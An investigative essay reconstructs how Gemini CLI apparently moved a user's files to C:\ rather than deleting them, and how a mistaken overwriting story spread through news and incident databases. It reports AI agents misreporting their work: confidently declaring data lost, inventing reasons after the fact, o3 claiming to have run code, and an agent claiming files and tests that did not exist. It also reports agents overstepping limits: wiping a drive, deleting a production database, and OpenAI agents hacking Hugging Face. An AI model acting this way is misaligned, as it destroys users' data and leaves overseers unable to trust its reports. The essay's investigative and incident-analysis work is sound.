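suttontom copied more than the one sentence about the deeper search. In the rest of the quotation, Gupta apologises for raising an alarm about deletion, says he should have searched his system more thoroughly, and thanks a GitHub user named amensel for "flagging this". He blames the agent's replies and a later "analysis" by Gemini and Claude, which "really sent me down a bad rabbit hole". He still considers the bug valid "from a user experience perspective", but "obviously not nearly as severe".

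All of this is second-hand, from a comment in which suttontom calls Gupta technically incompetent and accuses him of creating a false story. There are still good reasons to believe the quotation. suttontom linked to the issue number that the AI Incident Database gives for Gupta's report, so anyone could have checked the wording. The quoted text also concedes less than suttontom claimed. In it, Gupta insists that the bug was real, which someone inventing a retraction to clear Gemini CLI would be unlikely to include.

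suttontom's conclusion, that the event "never actually happened", is true only of the deletion. On Gupta's account, the program still moved his files to a place where neither of them could find them, and then told him that it had lost his data. And the quotation reads like an honest mistake, not a false story.

suttontom did not copy what amensel wrote. amensel may have worked out from the commands where the files had to be, or may just have told Gupta to search the whole drive. If amensel named C:\ in advance, that would be strong support for whatever reasoning led there.

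Gupta also edited his blog post at least once. The commenter scudsworth quoted an "UPDATE" from it in which Gupta says he is not a developer. The update doesn't mention finding the files, and nobody in the thread quotes a second one.

The phrase "in the C:\ root" could mean that the files were loose at the top of the drive or inside a folder there. The folder is more likely, both because the agent had tried to make one and because Windows, by default, lets an ordinary user create a folder at the top of C:\ but not a loose file. Unless Gupta was running the terminal as an administrator, he probably found a folder called "anuraag_xyz project" with his files in it.

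### What readers had predicted from the log

Two readers had come close to this answer from the session alone. Ukv saw no error under mkdir and thought that its path "doesn't point where expected", adding that the agent seemed to have permission to move files to the same location. For example, Ukv suggested, the commands might have run from somewhere inside Gemini's program folder, so that going up one level led to that folder instead of the desktop.

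daxfohl made two guesses that contradict each other. In one comment, daxfohl suggested that the tool had noticed that the destination was outside the project and had deleted the files instead of moving them, since that was at least "half way to the goal state". In the other, daxfohl could not imagine how a move could turn into a deletion. The files "have to be somewhere, just not on the desktop", daxfohl wrote, suggested "Maybe root folder", and advised looking further. This second comment is probably the later one, because it abandons the idea in the first.

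daxfohl also wondered whether the agent could have made a folder named "..". Windows doesn't allow this, because two dots always refer to the folder above.

The comments show only rough ages, so we can't prove that these predictions came before Gupta's reply. But neither reader mentions the reply, and daxfohl's advice to keep looking only makes sense if the files were still missing. daxfohl named the right place but didn't explain why. Ukv gave reasons and was right that the folder existed somewhere unexpected, but gave the wrong folder as an example.

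### Why a wrong working directory is not enough

The obvious explanation for a misplaced folder is that the shell started in the wrong directory. A shell running in `C:\Temp`, for instance, would have created `C:\anuraag_xyz project`, which matches what Gupta reportedly found.

In `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, the shell uses the working directory to find both the files matched by the asterisk and the destination. If the command had run from `C:\Temp`, it would have moved that folder's files and left Gupta's test folder alone. But the listing after the first move showed that the test folder's files were gone, so whatever went wrong must have changed the destination without changing the source.

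Ukv's example would do this because it involved a *symbolic link*, an entry that stands in for a folder somewhere else. A shell that entered the test folder through a link would list the right files, but two dots could lead to the folder containing the link. For the files to end up in `C:\`, the link would have had to be directly in `C:\`. No source mentions such a link on Gupta's computer, and the documented default was to run commands in the project root itself.

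Another possibility is that the test folder was directly under `C:\` all along, so every command did what the agent intended and Gupta looked in the wrong place. This is less likely because Gupta searched his desktop, presumably because he had put the test folder there, and clippyplz also understood the command output to show the desktop. PowerShell normally displays the working directory before each command, so the first line of the published log may show where the folder was.

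### What may have happened to the quotation marks

Another possible explanation is a fault in how the harness passed quotation marks to cmd.exe. It could have changed the destination but not the asterisk, because only the destination was in quotation marks. No source connects this fault with Gupta's case, so it is a hypothesis.

In the copied code for Gemini CLI's shell tool, Node.js puts quotation marks around the model's command and writes any inside it as `\"`. Many Windows programs read that as an ordinary quotation mark, but cmd.exe does not. Docs.rs' *Function spawn_shell* describes the same problem in the programming language Rust, whose usual method of starting shell commands also writes inner quotation marks as `\"`, so a command containing them "arrives mangled" at cmd.exe. The function on that page avoids this because it passes the text to Windows unchanged.

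For Gupta's mkdir command, the steps would have been:

```
1. The model writes:      mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"
2. Node.js builds:        cmd.exe /c "mkdir \"..\anuraag_xyz project\""
3. cmd.exe runs:          mkdir \"..\anuraag_xyz project\"
4. The path becomes:      \..\anuraag_xyz project\
5. Windows creates:       C:\anuraag_xyz project
```

In step 3, cmd.exe removes the first and last quotation marks on the line, which Node.js added. It keeps the inner pair and the two backslashes in front of them. In step 4, the remaining quotation marks hold together a name that contains a space, and then disappear. The backslashes stay, and cmd.exe reads them as part of the path.

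A Windows path that begins with a single backslash starts at the top of the current drive. The two dots then refer to the folder above that, but there isn't one, so Windows stays at the top and the new folder goes into `C:\`, assuming the test folder was on the C: drive.

Step 4 is the least certain because it assumes that cmd.exe accepts a quotation mark one character into a path and ignores it once it has read the name. Docs.rs confirms that the text arrives damaged but doesn't describe what mkdir or move would do with a path damaged this way.

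The same fault would affect the move:

```
The model writes:   move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"
cmd.exe runs:       move * \"..\anuraag_xyz project\"
```

The asterisk is unquoted, so it still matches the files in the test folder. The destination changes as before and leads to the folder that mkdir has just made in `C:\`. Both commands succeed and return zero. The Command field doesn't show the model that cmd.exe received different text.

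The fault would have produced no error because the path was relative. If the agent had used the full path, beginning with `C:\Users`, the extra backslash would have come before the `C:` and made the path invalid, and mkdir would probably have failed with a visible error.

The destination would also have ended in an extra backslash, which makes a move to a missing folder fail, as it did in fireattack's test. So if the hypothesis is right, Gupta's files could not have overwritten one another, even if mkdir had failed and the agent had moved them one at a time.

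### Checking the hypothesis against the rest of the session

The hypothesis fits the output clippyplz described, which showed nothing on the desktop with the project's name. A command such as `dir ..`, which lists the parent folder, has no quotation marks for Node.js to alter, so it would have listed the real desktop while the files were in `C:\`.

A quoting fault could also explain why the agent failed to reverse the moves, which most wrong-location explanations cannot easily do. To recover the files, the agent might have written `move "..\anuraag_xyz project\*" .`, where the last dot means the current folder. The fault would have added a backslash after the asterisk as well:

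```
The model writes:     move "..\anuraag_xyz project\*" .
The source becomes:   \..\anuraag_xyz project\*\
```

Windows would probably reject that source path, because the final backslash marks the asterisk as a folder. Nobody quotes the command the agent used, so this is only one way the attempt could have failed.

The subfolders are a harder test of the hypothesis. Suppose one of them was called notes, and the agent wrote `move "notes" "..\anuraag_xyz project"`. The first path would have become `\notes\`, cmd.exe would have looked for `C:\notes`, and the move would have failed. But the agent later described the test folder as empty, so the hypothesis works only if the agent left the subfolders' names unquoted. That would be natural for names without spaces, but language models often quote every path to be safe. If the log shows a successful move with a subfolder's name in quotation marks,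 the hypothesis is probably wrong.

The search commands could also refute this explanation. If the fault had been present, `dir "..\anuraag_xyz project"` would have resolved to the same wrong location as the moves and listed the missing files there. Because `dir` prints the full path of the folder it lists, the output would have shown the agent where the files were. So either the agent did not run that command with the fault present, or it failed to understand the result.

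According to WinBuzzer, Gupta's analysis blamed the agent for not making a "read-after-write" check, which means looking at the disk after a change to confirm that it worked. The advice is sensible, but a check that used the same quoted path would have found a folder and passed. The agent needed to check differently, for example by listing the parent folder without quotation marks, or to compare the path in the output with the one it expected.

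### Evidence from other software and from Gemini CLI's releases

Another Node.js program had trouble with quotation marks when it used `cmd /c start` to open web addresses. The repair, a code change listed as *fix*, adds the quotation marks explicitly and turns on `windowsVerbatimArguments`, which makes Node.js pass arguments to Windows unaltered. This is evidence that the problem affects Node.js as well as Rust, but it provides little evidence about folders and none about Gemini CLI.

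The main unknown is which version of Gemini CLI Gupta used. GitHub numbers bug reports and code changes in one sequence, which helps narrow it down. The release notes in NewReleases' *npm @google/gemini-cli 0.1.17-nightly.250809.f35921a7* list the change that prepared version 0.1.13 as number 4515. Gupta's report is number 4586, so he probably filed it soon after that release. But he may not have installed the update, and the copy of the shell tool on Hugging Face has no version number to compare.

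The copied code starts cmd.exe itself instead of using Node.js's built-in option for running shell commands. With that option, Node.js leaves the quotation marks alone when the shell is cmd.exe, so the hypothesis fails if Gupta's version used it.

NewReleases also lists several Windows fixes from soon after Gupta's report. Number 4634 is titled "Fix windows bugs + refactor tests", and number 4684 fixes Windows bugs in the code that handles file references in a user's message. Others make existing tests work on Windows. Gemini CLI evidently had several Windows bugs that summer, but none of these titles mentions quotation marks in shell commands. The title "Fix windows bugs" is too broad to confirm the hypothesis or rule it out.

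Someone could test the quoting step with a few lines of Node.js that start cmd.exe in the same way, run from any folder on the C: drive. Typing the agent's commands into a terminal would not test this step because it bypasses Node.js. The folder would appear on the desktop as the agent intended, and the tester might conclude that the commands had been fine. Readers who tried out moves by hand tested the move command but not the harness, and nobody in the thread reports running a test through Node.js.

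The hypothesis gains some support from leading to `C:\` specifically rather than just to some unexpected place. But this is weaker support than a prediction would have been, because anyone looking for a cause after Gupta's reply already knew where the files had turned up. The wrong-location explanation doesn't depend on this hypothesis, since the files could have gone to `C:\` for a reason nobody has thought of yet.

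### The three explanations compared

Readers took the first three observations in the table below from the session, while the fourth depends on suttontom's quotation. The overwriting explanation fits poorly even without the fourth observation. That observation matters much more for choosing between a wrong location and daxfohl's idea that the tool deleted the files, because a quiet deletion would also have left no error and no leftover file. Before Gupta's reply, the main argument against deletion was that the copied code contains no step that would turn a move into a deletion.

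| Observation | Overwriting | Wrong location | Deletion by the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error appeared under mkdir (Ukv) | Poor fit. mkdir would have had to fail without a message | Good fit. mkdir succeeded | Possible. The fault came later, during the move |
| The files left the test folder but the subfolders stayed (daxfohl, clippyplz) | Poor fit. A wildcard move of several files does not make them replace one another | Good fit. In cmd.exe the asterisk covers files only | Possible, if the tool deleted only what the asterisk covered |
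| No file named "anuraag_xyz project" was on the desktop (clippyplz) | Poor fit. The last file should have been there | Good fit. Everything went elsewhere | Good fit. Nothing was left to find |
| Gupta later found the files in `C:\` (suttontom, quoting Gupta) | Contradicts it. At most one file should have survived | Good fit. The files still existed in an unexpected place | Contradicts it. The files should no longer have existed |

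## How the account of destroyed files formed and spread

None of the surviving excerpts from the session mentions one file overwriting another. In its apology, Gemini CLI attributed the loss to a mkdir command that had "likely failed silently" and wrote that the files were in "an unknown location". The claim that files were overwritten first appears in Gupta's blog post. The incident databases later presented the failed mkdir as fact and omitted the unknown location.

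### The agent's apology as evidence

In its apology, the agent wrote, "I cannot find your files. I have lost your data." It had evidence for the first statement but not for a permanent loss, because it had only looked for a folder in a few places and failed to find it.

The strength of the language is also poor evidence, because Gemini used similar language about much smaller problems. In the thread that frontpage reproduces, wrs quoted Gemini 2.5 Pro as writing "my contributions have only made things worse" while debugging. antonvs had let Gemini make changes and build a program without intervening, and collected several apologies from that session, including "I am beyond embarrassed". Neither reported losing files.

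Another commenter, pona-a, thought it was manipulative for software to report a failure in distressed language, and said that a compiler doesn't present its errors like "a human bordering on a mental breakdown". The apology also contains no path, exit status or error message.

An agent's confession can be more useful if it names a specific command. In *Antigravity AI agent wiped my entire hard drive C:/*, a report on Google's developer forum about the company's later coding program Antigravity, the agent professed "infinite shame" but also named the command it blamed, `rmdir /s /q \`. That command deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation, and a lone backslash means the top of the current drive. This explanation still comes from the agent, but anyone with a log of the session could look for the command.

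### Whether to ask a model why it acted

Commenters in the thread on frontpage argued about whether such explanations are worth asking for. dkersten had watched Claude delete the files in a directory while redoing a task already marked as finished. When asked why, Claude replied that it had seen files there, so it had deleted them. chowells wondered why anyone would ask one of these tools that question, and argued that they have no capacity for metacognition (thinking about their own thinking), so they "roleplay" how a human might answer, and the answer never has any predictive power.

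gpm agreed about metacognition but pointed out that a model can still read its *context window*, the text it receives with each request. This normally includes the earlier commands and their results. Some tools don't show that text to the user, so the model may be able to see what happened when the user can't. The text is also often very long, and the model can get through it faster. gpm didn't claim that it reads better than a person, only that a quick and somewhat worse reading can show whether a closer look is worthwhile.

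ilikepi found it bizarre to expect a good diagnosis from the system that had produced the bad result from the same text. gpm answered that working out what went wrong is a different task from getting it right the first time, and gave an example in which Claude meant to remove one unused function, deleted the whole source file, noticed, and restored it unprompted. nullc suggested a test: write a fake conversation in which the model does something foolish, then ask it why. In nullc's experience the model invents a reason, such as having wanted to see whether the user was paying attention.

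It's a good test, since a model that explains invented actions as readily as real ones can't be remembering its reasons. But gpm's narrower claim still holds, because the invented actions are in the text the model reads.

Whether the agent could answer from the record depends on the question. If asked "What exit code did mkdir return?", it should have been able to copy out the answer, provided the harness worked as documented. Someone who asks "Why did mkdir fail?" assumes that it failed and invites the agent to guess. Nobody quoted what Gupta typed just before the apology, but the apology reads like an answer to the second question.

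Experiments from the same year support what chowells said about reasons. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of those cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. These results apply only loosely to Gupta's session because they concern reasoning written before an answer rather than an explanation given after a command.

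The research group Transluce (2025) reported in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* that OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code, although it had no tool for doing so in these tests. In one conversation, o3 gave a large number that it said it had tested and found to be prime. When the user objected that it was not prime, o3 said it had copied the number incorrectly. o3 had no real results to consult, whereas Gupta's agent had a record of every command and so had less need to guess.

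The opposite mistake to Gupta's also happens. In *Antigravity bug* (2026), another report on Google's forum, an agent running Gemini 3 Flash claimed to have written several files and passed the tests. The user checked the disk and the project's version history and found no new files and no commits. The agent then said it had been in a "simulated success loop". The user's checks are good evidence that the files didn't exist, but the loop is the agent's own theory and deserves about as much trust as the explanation "likely failed silently".

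### A post-mortem written with AI

Gupta disclosed that he had analysed the session with the help of AI, and later accounts took their technical explanation from that analysis. In it, the agent's guess went from "likely" to "almost certainly", apparently without any new evidence. A passage that do_not_redeem copied into the thread on frontpage then drops the doubt altogether, describing the renaming and overwriting as fact, "leaving only the last moved item".

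The apology had left open the possibility that the files were intact in an unknown location, but in the post's explanation they had replaced one another and were gone. The new explanation was persuasive partly because one of its steps, the renaming of a single file, does happen on Windows. Gupta had little chance of noticing that it didn't apply to his case.

According to the reply that suttontom quoted, Gupta consulted two models, Gemini and Claude. Another commenter, somehnguy, proposed a similar general safeguard, in which a second model challenges the first one's output by default. This works best when the second model has evidence the first lacked. If Gupta pasted the session into Claude, Claude would have read the apology along with the commands, and it could not have looked in `C:\`. Nobody has published what he asked either model. He may have asked only why his files had been destroyed,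 which would have wrongly assumed that they were.

The reader accelbred thought the post felt like Claude's writing, while magicalist thought it read like ChatGPT's, which shows that such impressions are unreliable. llm_nerd suspected "astroturfing", or disguised advertising, because the post ended with Gupta ready to pay for Claude, as an AI that "doesn't accidentally delete my files". There is no evidence of astroturfing, and Gupta also blames Claude in his reported retraction. But the wrong explanation had already led him to a conclusion about which product to buy. Several commenters replied that Claude had deleted some of their files.

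godelski was surprised that Gupta's disclaimer didn't make people distrust the analysis. In godelski's view, developers train language models to produce answers that people prefer, and the result is errors that are as hard to see as possible. Whether or not that is the reason, Gupta asked experts to check the analysis, and news sites repeated it before the experts had finished.

### What one check would have changed

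An *absolute path* gives the full location, starting from the drive letter, so it doesn't depend on the working directory. Assuming the test folder was on the desktop, if the agent had listed the desktop by its absolute path after running mkdir, it would have seen no folder called "anuraag_xyz project". It could not have told whether mkdir had failed or had created the folder in `C:\`, but it would have had a reason to stop while all of Gupta's files were still in the test folder. The worst outcome would then have been an empty folder in the wrong place.

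Even after the moves, one command could probably have ended the search:

```
dir /s C:\anuraag_xyz*
```

The `/s` makes `dir` search every folder below the starting point. The command needs no quotation marks because the asterisk covers the part of the name that contains the space. It should have listed a folder in `C:\` if the files had gone there, or a single file on the desktop if they had overwritten one another. The agent could probably have run the command through its shell tool, and Gupta could have typed it into his terminal.

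A check made through the harness can be wrong too. *grep_search returns false 0 results with absolute file paths*, a Windows user's post on Google's forum, reports that an agent's search tool found nothing whenever it was given an absolute file path. The agent then treated existing code as missing, and sometimes destroyed other code as a result. An empty result is more trustworthy if the same tool has just found something known to exist, such as the test folder itself.

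Most of the protections users described in the thread act before a command runs. kissgyorgy had a rule in Claude Code that blocked `rm`, the Linux command for deleting files. d4rkp4ttern recommended a hook, a script that the harness runs before each tool call, to catch dangerous commands and suggest alternatives. Neither was aimed at Gupta's problem, because his agent used ordinary commands to make a folder and move files into it.

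The Gemini CLI documentation puts the user's approval at the same point, and the steps it describes don't include a separate check of the disk afterwards. When approving the mkdir command, Gupta would have seen a path that looked correct.

daxfohl wanted a reliable way to reverse any sequence of changes, with a big warning before any command that has no way back. This could have rescued Gupta's files without anyone understanding where they had gone, provided that the harness recorded where Windows had really put them. A record of the path the agent had asked for would have led back to the desktop.

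### From the blog post to the news

The table shows the wording at each stage, from the session to the databases. The entry in the fifth row is number 1178 in the AI Incident Database, *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* (2025).

| Account | The folder | The files |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI's apology | mkdir "likely failed silently" | In "an unknown location", then "lost" |
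| Gupta's blog post | mkdir "almost certainly failed" | Each replaced the one before, "leaving only the last moved item" |
| Slashdot, summarising Mashable and the post | "non-existent" | "Only the last file survived" |
| WinBuzzer | "never created" | All but the last "permanently deleted" |
| AI Incident Database | "a failed directory creation command" | Moves "overwrote all but one file" |
| OECD | Not mentioned | "irreversible data loss" |

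Ars Technica's article, which Slashdot relayed on 24 July, reported that Gemini CLI had moved Gupta's files to a directory that never existed. It presented the case alongside that of Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, whose production database had been deleted about a week earlier by a coding agent from the company Replit. The Ukrainian site dev.ua reported that Lemkin's case had got Gupta interested in trying Gemini CLI on a Windows machine, which would explain the timing of the two stories. WinBuzzer called them "back-to-back failures" and part of "a disturbing new pattern". The same article mentions that Lemkin eventually got his data back.

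Mashable did the most checking. It contacted both Gupta and Google, and attributed the deletion to what "a GitHub user claims". But it also reported, in the excerpt on Slashdot, that Gemini "admitted the files were gone". "Admitted" implies that the files really were gone, so it presented the agent's guess as confirmation. WinBuzzer used "confession" in the same way, and the AI Incident Database describes the AI as "acknowledging" an irreversible failure.

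The quotations from the apology also left out its most informative part, which suggested that the files might still exist. Slashdot's excerpt skips from "likely failed silently" to "I cannot find your files", omitting the words about an unknown location and about the agent being unable to search outside the project. WinBuzzer left out the same words and the sentence about mkdir, so its readers never saw "likely". An editor would naturally cut this passage because it was the dull middle of a dramatic apology.

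WinBuzzer based its technical account on Gupta's "detailed post-mortem" and "technical analysis". Its article mentions none of the warnings he attached to that analysis and cites no test of the commands. LatestLY misidentified him as "a software developer who regularly used AI tools", which makes the mistake in his analysis harder to spot because readers would expect a developer to know how files move.

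A Slashdot reader complained that the site had run the story 37 hours earlier from a different source. Both articles relied on what Gupta had published, so they were not independent confirmation, though they could look like it. Another reader found the accident familiar, because many developers have written scripts that ignore a failed change of folder and then delete whatever is in the current one. Experienced developers may have accepted Gupta's explanation because they had seen similar accidents.

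Later stories have continued to focus on the apology. Landymore's Futurism article, *Google's AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive, Issues Groveling Apology*, reported a Reddit user's claim about Antigravity, and its headline quotes the agent saying how sorry it is.

### The databases, the missing correction and Google

The AI Incident Database worded its entry more carefully than the news sites, using "reportedly" in the title and "allegedly" in the description. But it relied on WinBuzzer's article and repeated the overwriting explanation in full. A copy of the entry from June 2026 still says that the moves overwrote all but one file. The database's product page, *Gemini CLI*, still said in late July 2026 that the tool had permanently deleted Gupta's files.

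An editor who opened the entry's link to issue 4586 could have found the correction there, if suttontom quoted it accurately. But the editor may have written the entry before Gupta replied, and the site has buttons for adding new reports and responses, so perhaps nobody sent the correction in. The database's editors chose Lemkin's case as a similar one, and its title also has "Loss of Production Data" in it but nothing about the recovery that WinBuzzer reported.

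The OECD monitor's entry is further from the evidence. The monitor collects and classifies news stories automatically, and it labels the summary and the reasons for the classification as AI-generated. The summary combines Gupta's report with separate research into security flaws in Gemini CLI, including one that let someone extract a user's data unnoticed. It refers to "hallucinated shell commands", although the commands readers quoted from Gupta's session were real Windows commands.

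The OECD entry calls the event an incident on the grounds that files were deleted, which counts as harm to property. If Gupta found his files, that reason no longer applies to his case. The entry has no correction, and an automatic system that reads the news could hardly have added one unless a news site had reported the retraction, which none of the coverage described here did. Mashable's article does not mention the files being found. Slashdot's page and the AI Incident Database's copy of WinBuzzer's article have no correction either, though WinBuzzer could have changed the original since.

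Google left Mashable's request unanswered, and there is no sign that it has made a public statement about Gupta's case since. According to the OECD summary, Google issued "urgent patches" after the reports of data loss and unauthorised code execution, but these were probably for the security flaws. The one documented answer to Gupta's bug report came from amensel, whom nobody in the thread identifies as a Google employee.

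## What made the log replayable and what most incident reports lack

Google gave no public explanation of the case, so strangers on Hacker News checked Gupta's report. They could do so because he had published commands that anyone with a Windows computer can run. Most reports of agent accidents can't be checked this way, including some about much larger losses.

A tester can reproduce an incident by typing the recorded commands into a terminal, passing them through the same version of the harness, or giving the model the original request again. Typing the commands is enough to test the overwriting explanation. Finding out where the folder went requires the harness as well, but neither question requires the model.

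### Typing the commands into a terminal

A replay in a terminal needs the exact text of the commands, the same shell, and a folder arranged like the original. To test the overwriting explanation, a tester would open cmd.exe, create a few files with different contents, and leave out the destination folder, since the explanation assumes that mkdir failed:

```
mkdir C:\replay\test
cd /d C:\replay\test
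echo first> a.txt
echo second> b.txt
echo third> c.txt
move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"
dir /s C:\replay
```

The last line lists everything under `C:\replay`. If Gupta's explanation is right, only one file will be left, named "anuraag_xyz project" and containing one of the three words. It will be in the test folder if he was also right about the location, or in the folder above if the file went where the path leads. If layer8 and Ukv are right about the error message, all three files will still be in the test folder. If llm_nerd is right, all three will be in a new folder. If all three files survive, wherever they are, the overwriting explanation is wrong, at least for that version of Windows.

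This takes about a minute and would also settle the argument between those commenters. It can't explain the folder in `C:\`, though, because it bypasses the harness.

### Passing them through the same harness

A harness can change the effect of a command without changing its wording. *Agent Shell tool silently no-ops*, a user's bug report on the forum for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, describes an example. When the project's path contained the character `#`, every command the agent ran did nothing, printed nothing and returned an exit status of zero. The same commands worked when the user typed them into Cursor's own terminal, so someone who replayed the session by hand would have missed the bug.

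To replay Gupta's session, the tester needs the version of Gemini CLI he used, or at least one from mid-July 2025. A current version would use the wrong shell, because Gemini CLI's documentation now specifies PowerShell on Windows. Google distributes the program through npm, a public collection of JavaScript packages that keeps old releases, so the tester can install an old version by its number.

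In place of the model, the tester can use a *stub*, a small program that sends the harness the recorded tool calls in order and ignores the replies:

```
1. Start the old harness in a test folder on the desktop.
2. The stub requests:  mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"
3. In a separate terminal, list the desktop and C:\.
4. The stub requests:  move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"
5. List the test folder, the desktop and C:\ again.
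```

The listings come from a separate terminal so that a fault in the harness can't affect them. If the folder appears in `C:\` at step 3, the harness can produce what Gupta reported, whether or not the quoting hypothesis explains it. If the folder appears on the desktop, the tester may have the wrong version, or something on Gupta's computer may have been the cause.

*Fix "filename, directory name, or volume label syntax is incorrect"* (Copilot, 2026), another repair to a Node.js program, by GitHub's coding agent, describes the same clash between Node.js and cmd.exe over quotation marks. The clash caused a visible error when a user opened a folder. The folder's path was probably a full one, and the quoting hypothesis predicts an error for a full path. The hypothesis still needs to be tested on a relative path like Gupta's.

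### Asking the model again

Re-elicitation can show, for example, how often Gemini creates a folder and moves files into it without checking the folder first. It wouldn't help settle either dispute about the files, because nobody disputes that Gupta's agent wrote those two commands.

It is also the hardest kind of reproduction, partly because a model's replies involve chance. The model produces text in short pieces called *tokens*. At each step it calculates how likely every possible next token is, and the software draws one at random, favouring the likelier ones. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly it favours them, and a number called the seed can make the random draws repeatable. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that incident reports include the temperature, the seed and the exact version of the model. A copy of a terminal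 screen, like Gupta's log, would not normally show the first two. Even at a temperature of zero, where the software always takes the likeliest token, small rounding differences on a company's servers can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, and that can alter the text that follows.

The differences build up over a session. If an agent had an 80% chance of making the same choice at each of six steps, it would repeat the whole sequence only about 26% of the time, so one failed attempt to reproduce a session proves little. Suppose that Gemini CLI would write Gupta's two commands in one session out of ten. A tester would have about a one-in-three chance of not seeing them in ten attempts, and would need 22 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing them at least once. Twenty attempts without a repeat would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up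 to about 14%. The 80% and one-in-ten rates are hypothetical. Nobody in the thread that frontpage reproduces reported giving the agent Gupta's request again.

The model may also have changed. OpenAI's April 2025 update made GPT-4o overly flattering, as Ezell and colleagues recount, and OpenAI was unsure which of its changes were responsible. Someone who used GPT-4o before and after that update was using two different models under one name. Companies also withdraw old models, and outsiders then can't repeat sessions that used them.

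A tester also needs the *system prompt*, the instructions that the developer sends to the model with every conversation and that the user often can't see. Ezell and colleagues mention that a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok in May 2025 made it bring up a political topic in unrelated conversations. Gemini CLI's system prompt is part of its public code. But a tester would still need whatever Gupta and the agent had discussed before "ok great, first of all", and the contents of his folder, since the agent may have read some of them.

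In *Cursor agent broke my project structure while pushing to Git*, a user reported that the agent had moved important files into the parent folder when asked only to upload the project. The steps to reproduce are to open a project in a folder with a certain name, ask the agent to "just push to git", and observe that it moves the files. This runs the agent again rather than replaying its original actions, so a developer who sees it behave properly has not shown that the report is false. The user also supplied four request IDs, which are probably more useful than the steps, but only to Cursor, because they should help it find the original sessions in its records.

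### What Gupta's log had, and what it lacked

The readers' best arguments depended on the exact wording of two commands. The asterisk showed that a single command had moved all the files, and the two dots showed that the folder should have been outside the test folder. A summary such as "the agent created a folder and moved the files" would have left out both details.

Even a close copy of a session can introduce doubt about what ran. gpm posted part of a session in which Claude deleted a source file by mistake and restored it. The command that restored it begins with `jj undo`, which uses the version-control program jj, and continues with `ji commit`. The `ji` may be gpm's typing error, but if Claude wrote it, the second half of the command probably failed. gpm also explained that the undo worked only because an earlier instruction had made Claude save its work after every command. Without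 that explanation, someone who replayed the excerpt could have got a different result.

The log was also easier to replay because the sequence was short. Each command changes the disk that the next one works on, so an early mistake in a replay makes every later result unreliable. Here, replaying one mkdir and one move was enough to test the main claim.

Many readers had Windows or remembered DOS, so they could check for themselves what a wildcard move to a missing folder does. This mattered more than the quality of Microsoft's documentation, which doesn't cover that case. If the system had been unusual, they would have had to trust Gupta's reading of the manual or find someone else who had the system.

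Refuting the overwriting explanation did not require the harness's source code. But if the harness had not been open source, nobody outside Google could have known how it passed commands to cmd.exe, and the quoting hypothesis would be little more than a guess.

Finally, Gupta was free to publish his log. He was working with his own experimental code in a folder he had made for tests, so he had no customers or employer's secrets to protect. Reports to public incident databases are voluntary, and Ezell and colleagues point out that these reports usually omit sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning. Because Gupta attached his log, readers of the AI Incident Database can at least look for the evidence behind its entry.

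His explanation lasted as long as it did partly because the log had gaps. Without the shell's working directory, the version of Gemini CLI or a full listing of the drive, readers could show that the explanation was unlikely, but they couldn't find his files.

### What other incidents left behind

Jason Lemkin's loss of a database to Replit's agent, in the same month, is much harder to replay. A production database holds a company's live data and changes constantly, so outsiders couldn't have rebuilt Lemkin's as it was before the deletion, and he could hardly have published a copy. But a commenter in the thread on frontpage linked to a story about an apology from Replit's chief executive, so the company that ran the agent had accepted that something went wrong, unlike in Gupta's case. The apology doesn't establish the cause. The later recovery of the data is better evidence of whether the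 loss was permanent than a command log would be.

*Antigravity AI agent wiped my entire hard drive C:/* quotes the agent's confession, in which it blames "a code error". A model writes its confession after the event, so a command named in it may not be the one that ran. The confession also includes a warning that deleted files can become unrecoverable if new data overwrites them on the disk. The warning is correct and is a good reason to do any replay on a different computer.

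*Agent Shell*, another report on Cursor's forum, is a better model for someone with a similar problem. The user gave the exact command, the working directory, and the agent's goal, which was to delete one temporary folder. The user reports that the deletion spread to the top of the drive, and blames a combination of quotation marks, backslashes and running the command from inside the folder it was deleting. An expert can test each part of that explanation on a spare machine. The command also contains the same `\"` pairs that the quoting hypothesis proposes for Gupta's session, and the user likewise thinks they sent an operation to the top of a drive. This is one user's diagnosis, but it concerns the same shell.

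*Formal Complaint Regarding Deletion of a Critical Project File*, Tolochko's post on Google's developer forum, is at the other extreme. Tolochko had lost a central file of a messaging project. He asked Google to verify the deletion "through your internal logs and records" and asked whether it could restore the file from a backup. His complaint may be accurate, but a stranger can't test it without the records he believes Google has.

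OpenAI had most of the evidence in a far more serious case, the multi-day hack of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. OpenAI published its own report in August. It also allowed an outside investigation, which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. They write that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

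That is a useful assurance, but readers have to trust the investigators about what was important. Gupta's readers could reject his conclusion because they had the commands he drew it from. Under *Brief independent investigation*, a commenter on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, raised a related objection. The commenter criticised OpenAI's "extremely restrictive terms for access" and wanted an outside body to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents.

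A public replay of the Hugging Face incident would be impractical and unwise. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), about 1,200 agents took part in the shared activity from separate sandboxes, and what each one did could depend on messages from the others. Publishing every command would also give readers instructions for an attack. For an incident like this, independent reviewers with access to the full records are a more realistic safeguard than a downloadable log.

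The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's later proposal for more thorough investigations. Investigators would establish which models took part, what safeguards were active and how the agents' reasoning developed. They would also ask whether an agent would have done something worse under different circumstances, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. They couldn't answer the question about different circumstances from a log, because a log records only what happened. They would have to re-elicit the behaviour by running the model many times, which wasn't essential in the case of Gupta's files. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests publishing narrower findings sooner.

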